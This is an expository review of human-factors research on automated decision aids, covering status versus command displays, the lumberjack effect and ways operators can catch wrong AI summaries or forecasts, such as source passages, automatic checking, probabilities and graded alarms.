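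The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and performance dropped more with the command display. Inaccurate information also did more harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. The errors came mainly from pilots who followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

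*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a command and control simulation by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) that compared four aids. One gave participants information, and the other three supported the decision itself to different extents. All four helped when they were accurate, but participants with inaccurate aids made worse decisions than they did unaided, especially when the aid named a single best decision.

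Consistent results from three different tasks are good evidence that a wrong recommendation can do more harm than a wrong description. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition may be too strict, because whether a status display is the better choice depends on how often the aid is wrong.

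Suppose pilots handle 90% of icing encounters correctly with an accurate status display and 95% with an accurate command display. With inaccurate displays, the figures are 60% and 40%. If *q* is the share of encounters in which the display is wrong, the command display is better overall when

5 × (1 − *q*) > 20 × *q*,

which means when it is wrong less than 20% of the time. But if a mistake made with a wrong display does ten times as much damage as other mistakes, the limit falls to about 2.4%. An airline would need both the error rate and the cost of errors to choose between the displays, and the experiment wasn't designed to estimate either.

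### Ranking 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the broader claim that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch.

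The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over a later stage of the work or does more of the work within a stage. An aid that names a fault ranks below one that also recommends a repair, and working without an aid ranks lowest. They then ranked the conditions by their results, counting two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

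To compare the two rankings, they calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment. In these experiments, where no two conditions had the same degree of automation, it equals

τ = (*A* − *D*) / √(*N* × (*N* − *T*))

where *N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *A* is the number in which the more automated condition had the higher result, *D* is the number in which it had the lower result, and *T* is the number of ties. Tau runs from −1 to 1. Finally, the researchers averaged it across experiments.

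| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

The averages fit the lumberjack claim. As automation increased, people tended to perform better and report less workload while the automation worked, but they knew less about the situation and performed worse when they had to take over.

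These figures don't measure the size of the effects. An extra second to find a fault counts as much as an extra minute if both differences are statistically significant, and a large difference in a small experiment may count as a tie. Tau can also be high even if recommending is no better than informing. For example, if an experiment compares no aid, a diagnosis, and a diagnosis with a recommendation, and the two aids tie but both do better than no aid, tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

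The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. Manual performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The tests were one-tailed, which means they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, neither average would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

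The failures that the meta-analysis measured also don't match the claim about wrong advice. They were complete breakdowns, in which the aid stopped working and the person had to do the task by hand. When a pilot receives a wrong recommendation, the display still appears to work. The meta-analysis also counted following wrong advice as a loss of situation awareness, which makes it harder to use its situation awareness result to explain why people follow wrong advice.

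The researchers placed the turning point between analysing information and selecting an action. Six experiments compared aids on both sides of this boundary. Their average tau for manual performance after a failure was −0.90, much worse than the −0.337 for all experiments. But according to the published values, only two of the six measured this outcome, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

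One of the two was the 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, which gives a closer look at the boundary. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Nine kinds of fault could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies. To fix one, a student had to identify the cause, send the right repair order and control the affected supply by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. One group had no aid, and the others had one of three:

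- an aid that diagnosed the fault;
- an aid that also listed the actions to take;
- an aid that also carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them.

Students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds. They also had other work, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

The students had trouble taking over by hand only after using the aid that carried out the actions. In this experiment, manual performance dropped between recommending and acting, one step later than the turning point in the meta-analysis. The aids also did not differ in how often students skipped checks or followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues had expected both to increase with more automation, as the theory about thinking from evidence to action would predict. Students who were given only a diagnosis still had to choose the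 repair themselves, but they were no more likely to notice that the diagnosis was wrong.

In an earlier experiment with a version of the same simulation, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) even found better recovery with more automation. Participants whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended actions, and they coped better when it failed completely. The veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results. Still, people may check more carefully when they know the automation is about to act.

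### Experienced operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the 18 experiments provide little evidence about real control rooms. Only four used participants who were not students. In one, military personnel did a task outside their expertise and performed worse with more automation, even when the automation worked. Two others, one with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any measured outcome. In the fourth, Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, performance improved with more automation when the information was accurate.

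Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation are useful to people who design or run complex systems. They quote an FAA report about airlines that had defined levels of automation for their pilots on a simple scale. The airlines dropped the scale because pilots can combine features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that don't fit it. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

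Two years later, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures, with different degrees of computer support, in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. Situation awareness rose with more automation instead of falling, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as the lumberjack claim predicts.

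Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important criticism was that the simulated failure was a plant valve that didn't close, while the software supporting the crew kept working. Software that helps a crew manage faults might well help with a stuck valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the software itself is wrong. The experiment also didn't measure performance in routine conditions, which is half of the trade-off.

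They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked crews which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference in how crews handled failures. Wickens and colleagues gave more weight to the crews' own ratings, in which crews reported more problems with being "out of the loop" as automation increased.

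Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In accidents, the software often works as designed but acts on bad data from a sensor or another part of the system. An operator may be able to recognise and predict such failures, whereas in most laboratory experiments the automation fails at random and for no visible reason.

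The criticism of the nuclear experiment is sound, but it also shows that the defenders have little evidence from comparable settings. Neither side has compared the effects of a wrong diagnosis and a wrong recommendation on a large number of experienced operators. The nuclear experiment varied support for carrying out procedures, so even with ideal measures it would not have settled whether describing a situation is safer than recommending an action. The most relevant evidence from trained operators is still Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots, which had only nine in each group.

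There is generally less research on recommendations. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) notes that most earlier work on how reliability, difficulty and transparency affect the use of an aid tested only aids that diagnose. Its experiments used an aid that recommended how to avoid collisions between ships.

### When a diagnosis works as a recommendation

A diagnosis counts as analysis in the four-function model, but some diagnoses leave the operator much less choice than others. A trained pilot has essentially one response to "tailplane icing", so the status display was nearly equivalent to an instruction. "Low blood pressure, cause unclear" gives a doctor many options, and a nurse who reads it has more reason to examine the patient.

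"Sepsis" is closer to the icing case, since many hospitals have a standard set of tests and treatments that staff start as soon as they suspect it. A summary can therefore direct a nurse without containing an instruction. If it reads "Sepsis. Antibiotics not yet given", both statements are descriptions, but most readers would take the second as a request. Removing every imperative verb from such summaries would probably do little to change how staff respond.

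Leaving out the alternatives has a similar result. Suppose a patient is short of breath, and the record supports three explanations: pneumonia (60%), a blood clot in the lung (25%) and heart failure (15%). A summary that reports only "shortness of breath due to pneumonia" gives the most likely explanation, but it gives the reader no reason to order a scan for a clot. If missing a clot is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a clot is above 1/51, or about 2%. Omitting the clot from the summary in effect treats a 25% chance as too small to act on.

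Such a summary counts as a recommendation under the test that Parasuraman and colleagues use, even though it doesn't mention treatment. If it gave all three explanations with their probabilities, the doctor could weigh the consequences.

An experiment on helicopter navigation suggests that showing pilots a range of options can be safer than recommending one. Eight pilots flew with a basic navigation display, a display that suggested a single route, and a display that showed the limits within which any route would work. In unusual situations, they chose the best route in 14 of 16 cases with both the basic display and the display of limits, but in only 6 of 16 with the suggested route. The pilots still preferred the suggestion, particularly in the unusual situations. The difference is large, although the experiment was small. The display of limits also shows that software can do substantial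 analysis without narrowing the choice to one answer.

Showing operators a second answer may not be enough to protect them from a model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions for which an AI model had low confidence in its answer. The model's top answer was right for 46 questions and wrong for 76. Showing people its top two answers made them considerably more accurate on the 46 questions but gave no significant benefit on the 76. When people saw model output that was wrong, they adopted a wrong answer from it more than half the time.

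The experiment did not involve operators or summaries, but it suggests that offering alternatives has limits. A list of two diagnoses helps a doctor who might otherwise have accepted the first, provided one of them is right. If neither is, the list may still look complete, and the doctor has to reject two suggestions instead of one.

### Following less often or judging better

People may cope better with a wrong description than with a wrong recommendation because they think harder about the evidence, or just because they follow descriptions less often. These explanations are hard to separate, since following an aid less often also produces the lumberjack pattern, in which the type of aid that helps more when it is right also does more harm when it is wrong.

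Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they work alone, and when given an aid, they either copy it or ignore it. If they copy a recommendation 80% of the time, they are right in 94% of cases when the aid is right and 14% when it is wrong. If they copy a description 50% of the time, the figures are 85% and 35%. The description looks safer when the aid fails and less helpful when it works, although people cannot tell good output from bad in either condition. If the aid is right 90% of the time, people do better overall with the recommendation, at 86% compared with 80%.

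*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this kind of shift in an experiment with an AI that used more than one kind of data and was right in 75% of trials. The experiment varied whether people saw the AI's advice broken down into its parts. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so the presentations that led people to follow it more often also led to more correct decisions.

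*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) shows why it is risky to judge a design only by what happens when the aid is wrong. With misleading AI advice, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. Participants only had to give an answer, so the AI's answer was both an assessment and a recommendation.

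The professionals lost less, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison of the groups. But they seem to have gained little from good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only about 10% of the time, compared with about 31% for the non-experts. In the art task, people who did better with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42). Some of the apparent good judgement was therefore probably a general reluctance to follow the AI.

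None of these recent experiments compared a description of a situation with a recommended action, so they test the claim only indirectly. They do suggest another explanation for the older comparisons. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, inaccurate displays did less harm when they gave only the status, but this may be because pilots relied less on the status display whether or not it was accurate. A fair test would give the same operators both descriptions and recommendations, some right and some wrong, and record whether they rejected more of the wrong outputs when given only a description, without also rejecting more of the right ones.

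## What helps operators catch a wrong prediction or summary

A safeguard improves detection only if operators get better at telling an aid's errors from its correct output, rather than rejecting more of both. It also has to be quick to use, because checking takes up some of the time the automation saves.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a patient's record takes 10 minutes to read and its summary takes 2, so a nurse who reads only the summary saves 8 minutes. If the summary contains 12 claims and she spends 30 seconds checking each one against the record, checking takes 6 minutes and she saves only 2. For six patients, checking every claim adds 36 minutes to the start of her shift.

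Most of these checks find nothing. If each claim has a 1.5% chance of being invented, close to the rate per sentence that Asgari and colleagues found, and the errors are independent, all 12 claims are sound in about 83% of summaries. Skipping a check saves the nurse 6 minutes immediately, while any harm may appear days later on another ward. Each uneventful shift then makes it easier for her to skip the next check.

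Checking all 12 claims would still not reveal a missing allergy, because none of the claims mentions it. To look for omissions, she has to read the record as well as the summary. That takes 12 minutes, 2 more than reading the record alone. A summary can therefore save time only if its reader accepts some risk that it is incomplete.

She could compromise by checking only the claims that would change the patient's treatment. If there are four, the check takes 2 minutes and she still saves 6 minutes. But she has to recognise which claims matter, and an error can make an important claim look routine.

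### Sources, passages and explanations

The simplest safeguard is to keep the raw data available, so that an operator who doubts an output can check what it came from. Highlighting does this, unlike filtering, which hides some of the data. The safeguard works only if the operator looks at the data, and in the targeting study described earlier, a misleading marker drew pilots' attention even though the whole scene was visible.

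For text, the raw data are the source documents. A designer can provide them whole, link each claim to the relevant passages, or have a language model explain why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these three options with 162 members of the US public. Participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. One article described a Scottish study in which putting out carrion for predators cut the rate of nest raids from 53% to 22%. One false answer was that feeding the predators had raised breeding success by 35%.

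The researchers arranged for about 30% of the answers to be wrong. One group of 54 could search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only a model's explanation. The published accuracy and acceptance rates also show roughly how many errors each group caught. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that a group rejected is

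½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

The table gives this figure and the matching one for correct answers.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
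| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The explanations raised people's trust in the AI and made them worse at detecting errors. People who read them missed more than half of the errors, and were just as confident in their own judgements as the other groups. A designer who looked only at accuracy and speed would still choose the explanations, because the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

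The passages did not clearly improve detection either. People who saw them rejected more wrong answers than those with the full article, but also more correct ones. As with alarms, signal detection theory can separate people's skill at judging answers from their general tendency to reject them. Calculated from these averages, *d*′ is about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanations. These values are rough, but they suggest that the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. The main benefit of the passages was that each judgement took 28% less time than with the full article.

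At these speeds, the nurse would need about 9 minutes to check 12 claims by searching the record, which is more time than the summary saved her. With linked passages, she would need 6.6 minutes and would still save 1.4 minutes.

A high rate of false rejections is also a bigger problem when errors are rare. If 3 of every 100 claims were wrong and readers rejected claims at the same rates as the passage group, they would catch two or three errors and reject about 15 correct claims. They might go back to the record after each rejection. Readers would probably become less suspicious as they learned that errors were rare, and would then miss more of them.

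Links work better for some claims than for others. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that combined several facts, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations, and probably more accurate than those with passages. Clinical summaries contain many such claims. If a summary states that potassium fell after insulin, a link to two laboratory results supports the fall but doesn't show that it followed insulin. Links also run only from the summary to the record, so a fact the summary omits has no link.

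The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed the model to justify it, though it sometimes objected anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Irons and colleagues suggest explaining the case for and against an answer, which reduced excessive reliance in earlier fact-checking research but did not eliminate it. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might have been harder to persuade.

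### Automatic checking against the record

Software can also make the comparison. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks a summary in four steps:

1. It splits the summary into separate statements.
2. It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the results as facts.
3. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions.
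4. A language model judges whether the facts support the statement, fail to support it or do not address it, and gives a reason.

One test summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason a patient needed a breathing tube. The retrieved notes showed that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterwards, so VeriFact marked the claim unsupported. A reader could easily have missed this error, because the patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

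Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries of 100 patients. Three clinicians judged each statement, and a majority vote, with further review where needed, set the correct verdict. On model-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact matched this verdict for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of shorter claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims. The researchers conclude that VeriFact may be better than the average clinician at this task.

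That comparison favours the software, because it measures VeriFact against a panel's considered verdict and each clinician against another fallible clinician. If each clinician is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, two of them agree with a probability of about

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This equals 88.5% when *p* is about 94%, and 84.7% when *p* is about 92%. By this estimate, VeriFact was about as good as a typical clinician on sentences and worse on shorter claims. Agreement figures are also a weak guide to how well a checker finds errors. If 90% of statements are correct, a program that approved everything would agree with the panel 90% of the time.

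Clinicians also often disagreed about errors. When at least one of the three judged a claim in a model-written summary to be unsupported, the average agreement between pairs was 34%. A two-to-one split gives agreement in one of the three pairs, or 33%, so all three clinicians seldom identified the same error. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the task, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, checking 12 claims would take 29 minutes, nearly three times as long as reading the record in the nurse's example.

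Software could reduce the checking time. If it flagged 2 of the 12 claims and the nurse checked only those, at 30 seconds each, she would still save 7 minutes. But she would have less reason to check the other ten, and could miss errors the software had approved. The study did not test whether clinicians who saw VeriFact's verdicts caught more errors. The results for model-written explanations are a reason to show the retrieved notes beside each verdict, so that readers can judge the evidence themselves.

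VeriFact does not check for omissions. It also treats everything in the record as true, so a mistake that staff have since corrected can still count as support. It does worse when the writer knows things that the notes leave out. On clinicians' own summaries, agreement was about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts. If a nurse adds something she learned at the bedside to a draft, the software may flag it as an error.

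### Showing uncertainty

Operators can use a probability beside a forecast to judge how often to expect an error and prepare for one when the stakes justify it, but they cannot tell from it which forecasts are wrong. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested this with a computer game about salting roads (*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, 2012). LeClerc gives a fuller account in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

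Students saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%. All students saw the temperature forecast, and some also saw the chance of freezing or a recommendation based on the 17% threshold. For students who began with the more accurate set of forecasts, the table shows how far their average decision fell short of the best possible one.

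| Information shown | Average shortfall per decision | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage chance of freezing | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and chance as "days out of 100" | $205 | 2.8 |

Students made better decisions when they saw a probability, and it didn't matter much how the forecast expressed it. They also trusted the forecasts more, and unlike the trust that explanations created, this trust accompanied better decisions. When the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw probabilities lost less than the others. If the roads freeze after a forecast of 35°F, the forecast seems plainly wrong, but a forecast of a 20% chance of freezing doesn't, because it included that possibility.

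The recommendation was always the best choice on average, yet it did not reliably improve the value of students' decisions. In a second experiment, LeClerc showed some students the arithmetic behind the 17% threshold and told others why following the recommendation would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or the value of their decisions. Explanations of AI answers also failed to improve judgement, but they did make people too willing to agree.

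Seeing the probability of freezing led to worse decisions when the risk was low. At 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not, although salting was the better choice. A risk of one in five probably seemed too small to justify paying for salting. In a third experiment, students who saw both a probability and a recommendation made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. No group in that experiment saw a probability alone, so its results don't show how much the recommendation added.

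Later studies mostly support the use of probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the number of false alarms in a similar task. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people followed the advice less often and made worse decisions when 68% of salting recommendations were false than when 64% were. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. The review *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* concludes that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well.

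Adding probabilities to a forecast can improve decisions only slightly. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), 398 students used real snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open through heavy snow. The average decision fell short of the best one by 1.43 points with probabilities and 1.47 without them. In the salting game, probabilities had cut the shortfall by about a third.

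Students in the snow experiment saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday for the same Wednesday. They trusted the forecasts slightly more when the two differed, perhaps because they took the change as a sign that the outcome was uncertain. In earlier experiments, where the differences were smaller and more artificial, people trusted forecasts less when they differed. If the newer result holds for operators, keeping old forecasts on the screen should not destroy their trust. The old forecasts could also help them spot faults such as the leaking tank described earlier.

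Someone also has to make sure the probabilities in an uncertainty display are accurate. Burgeno and Joslyn describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which the event happened half the time regardless of the stated probability, and adding the probabilities had no effect. Nearly all this evidence comes from students, who had no radar screen or patient to compare with the forecast. It shows that probabilities help people decide how to act on an imperfect forecast, but not that they help people notice a faulty one.

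### Alarms graded by likelihood

A graded alarm applies the same idea to alerts. It might show yellow when a problem is possible and red when it is likely, instead of a single red light. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared three designs in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students did subtraction problems while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not inspect it themselves. All three systems distinguished sound containers from faulty ones equally well, and each gave 68 alerts, but they divided the alerts into different numbers of levels.

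| System | Alerts | Share that were true | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 68 red | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 52 yellow | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | 16 red | 88% | 16 |
| | 18 amber | 50% | 12 |
| | 34 yellow | 18% | 1 |

With one alert level, students acted on just over half of the alerts. With two or three levels, they acted on every red alert and ignored most yellow ones. Since they could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, their responses imply about 22 unnecessary repairs with one level, 10 with two and 9 with three. Using more levels did not significantly reduce the number of faults they missed. In the three-level system, they nearly always ignored the 34 yellow alerts, about six of which were true.

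Graded alarms therefore reduced wasted effort but did not clearly make the plant safer. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students with three alarm levels acted on red and amber and ignored yellow, as if they had only two choices. A single alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. If it had sounded only for the red and amber cases, about 68% of its alerts would have been true.

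Operators who can inspect the data may have less need for graded alarms. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey note in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* that such access already counters the cry-wolf effect, because operators can test an alarm before they dismiss it. In their experiments, graded alarms had no advantage over simple ones, even when the researchers made the data harder to consult. However, each inspection takes attention from the operator's other tasks. Graded alarms avoid this by putting the extra information in the alert itself.

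### Feedback and training on errors

Operators who have seen an aid fail may check it more often. In the engine-fault experiment described earlier, people whose automation alternated between good and bad periods caught far more of its misses than people whose automation was steady. But seeing errors can also make people distrust good output.

The salting game showed this side effect. Students who began with the poor forecasts did worse with the accurate ones later, with an average shortfall of $169 per decision, compared with $111 for those who saw the accurate forecasts first. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less, and seeing probabilities no longer helped them. *Weathering Climate Change* found a similar pattern among farmers who played experimental games with probabilistic forecasts. Those who had false alarms performed worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real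 forecast service.

In both studies, participants learned that the forecasts could be wrong but were not taught how to tell when. So they had no reason to distrust one forecast more than another, unlike the controller described earlier, who knew that straight-line projections fail when aircraft turn.

Feedback worked in the simulated chemical plant. Students practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and the researchers then told them how often each colour was right. The students' later responses followed those rates closely. Ward staff get little feedback of this kind about omissions from summaries in their ordinary work. Training could provide it by pairing practice records with summaries that contain planted errors, including omissions. Trainees would have to read each record as well as its summary to find the omissions. At 12 minutes each, 20 practice cases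 would take four hours. Trainers would also need to include summaries without errors and count how often trainees wrongly rejected them, because otherwise a trainee could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

A hospital could also audit a sample of real summaries and tell staff where the errors were. Suppose it found that 1 in 20 statements about medicines was wrong, but only 1 in 500 of those about laboratory results. A nurse with time to check only four claims would then do best to check ones about medicines, unless an error in a laboratory result would do at least 25 times as much harm.
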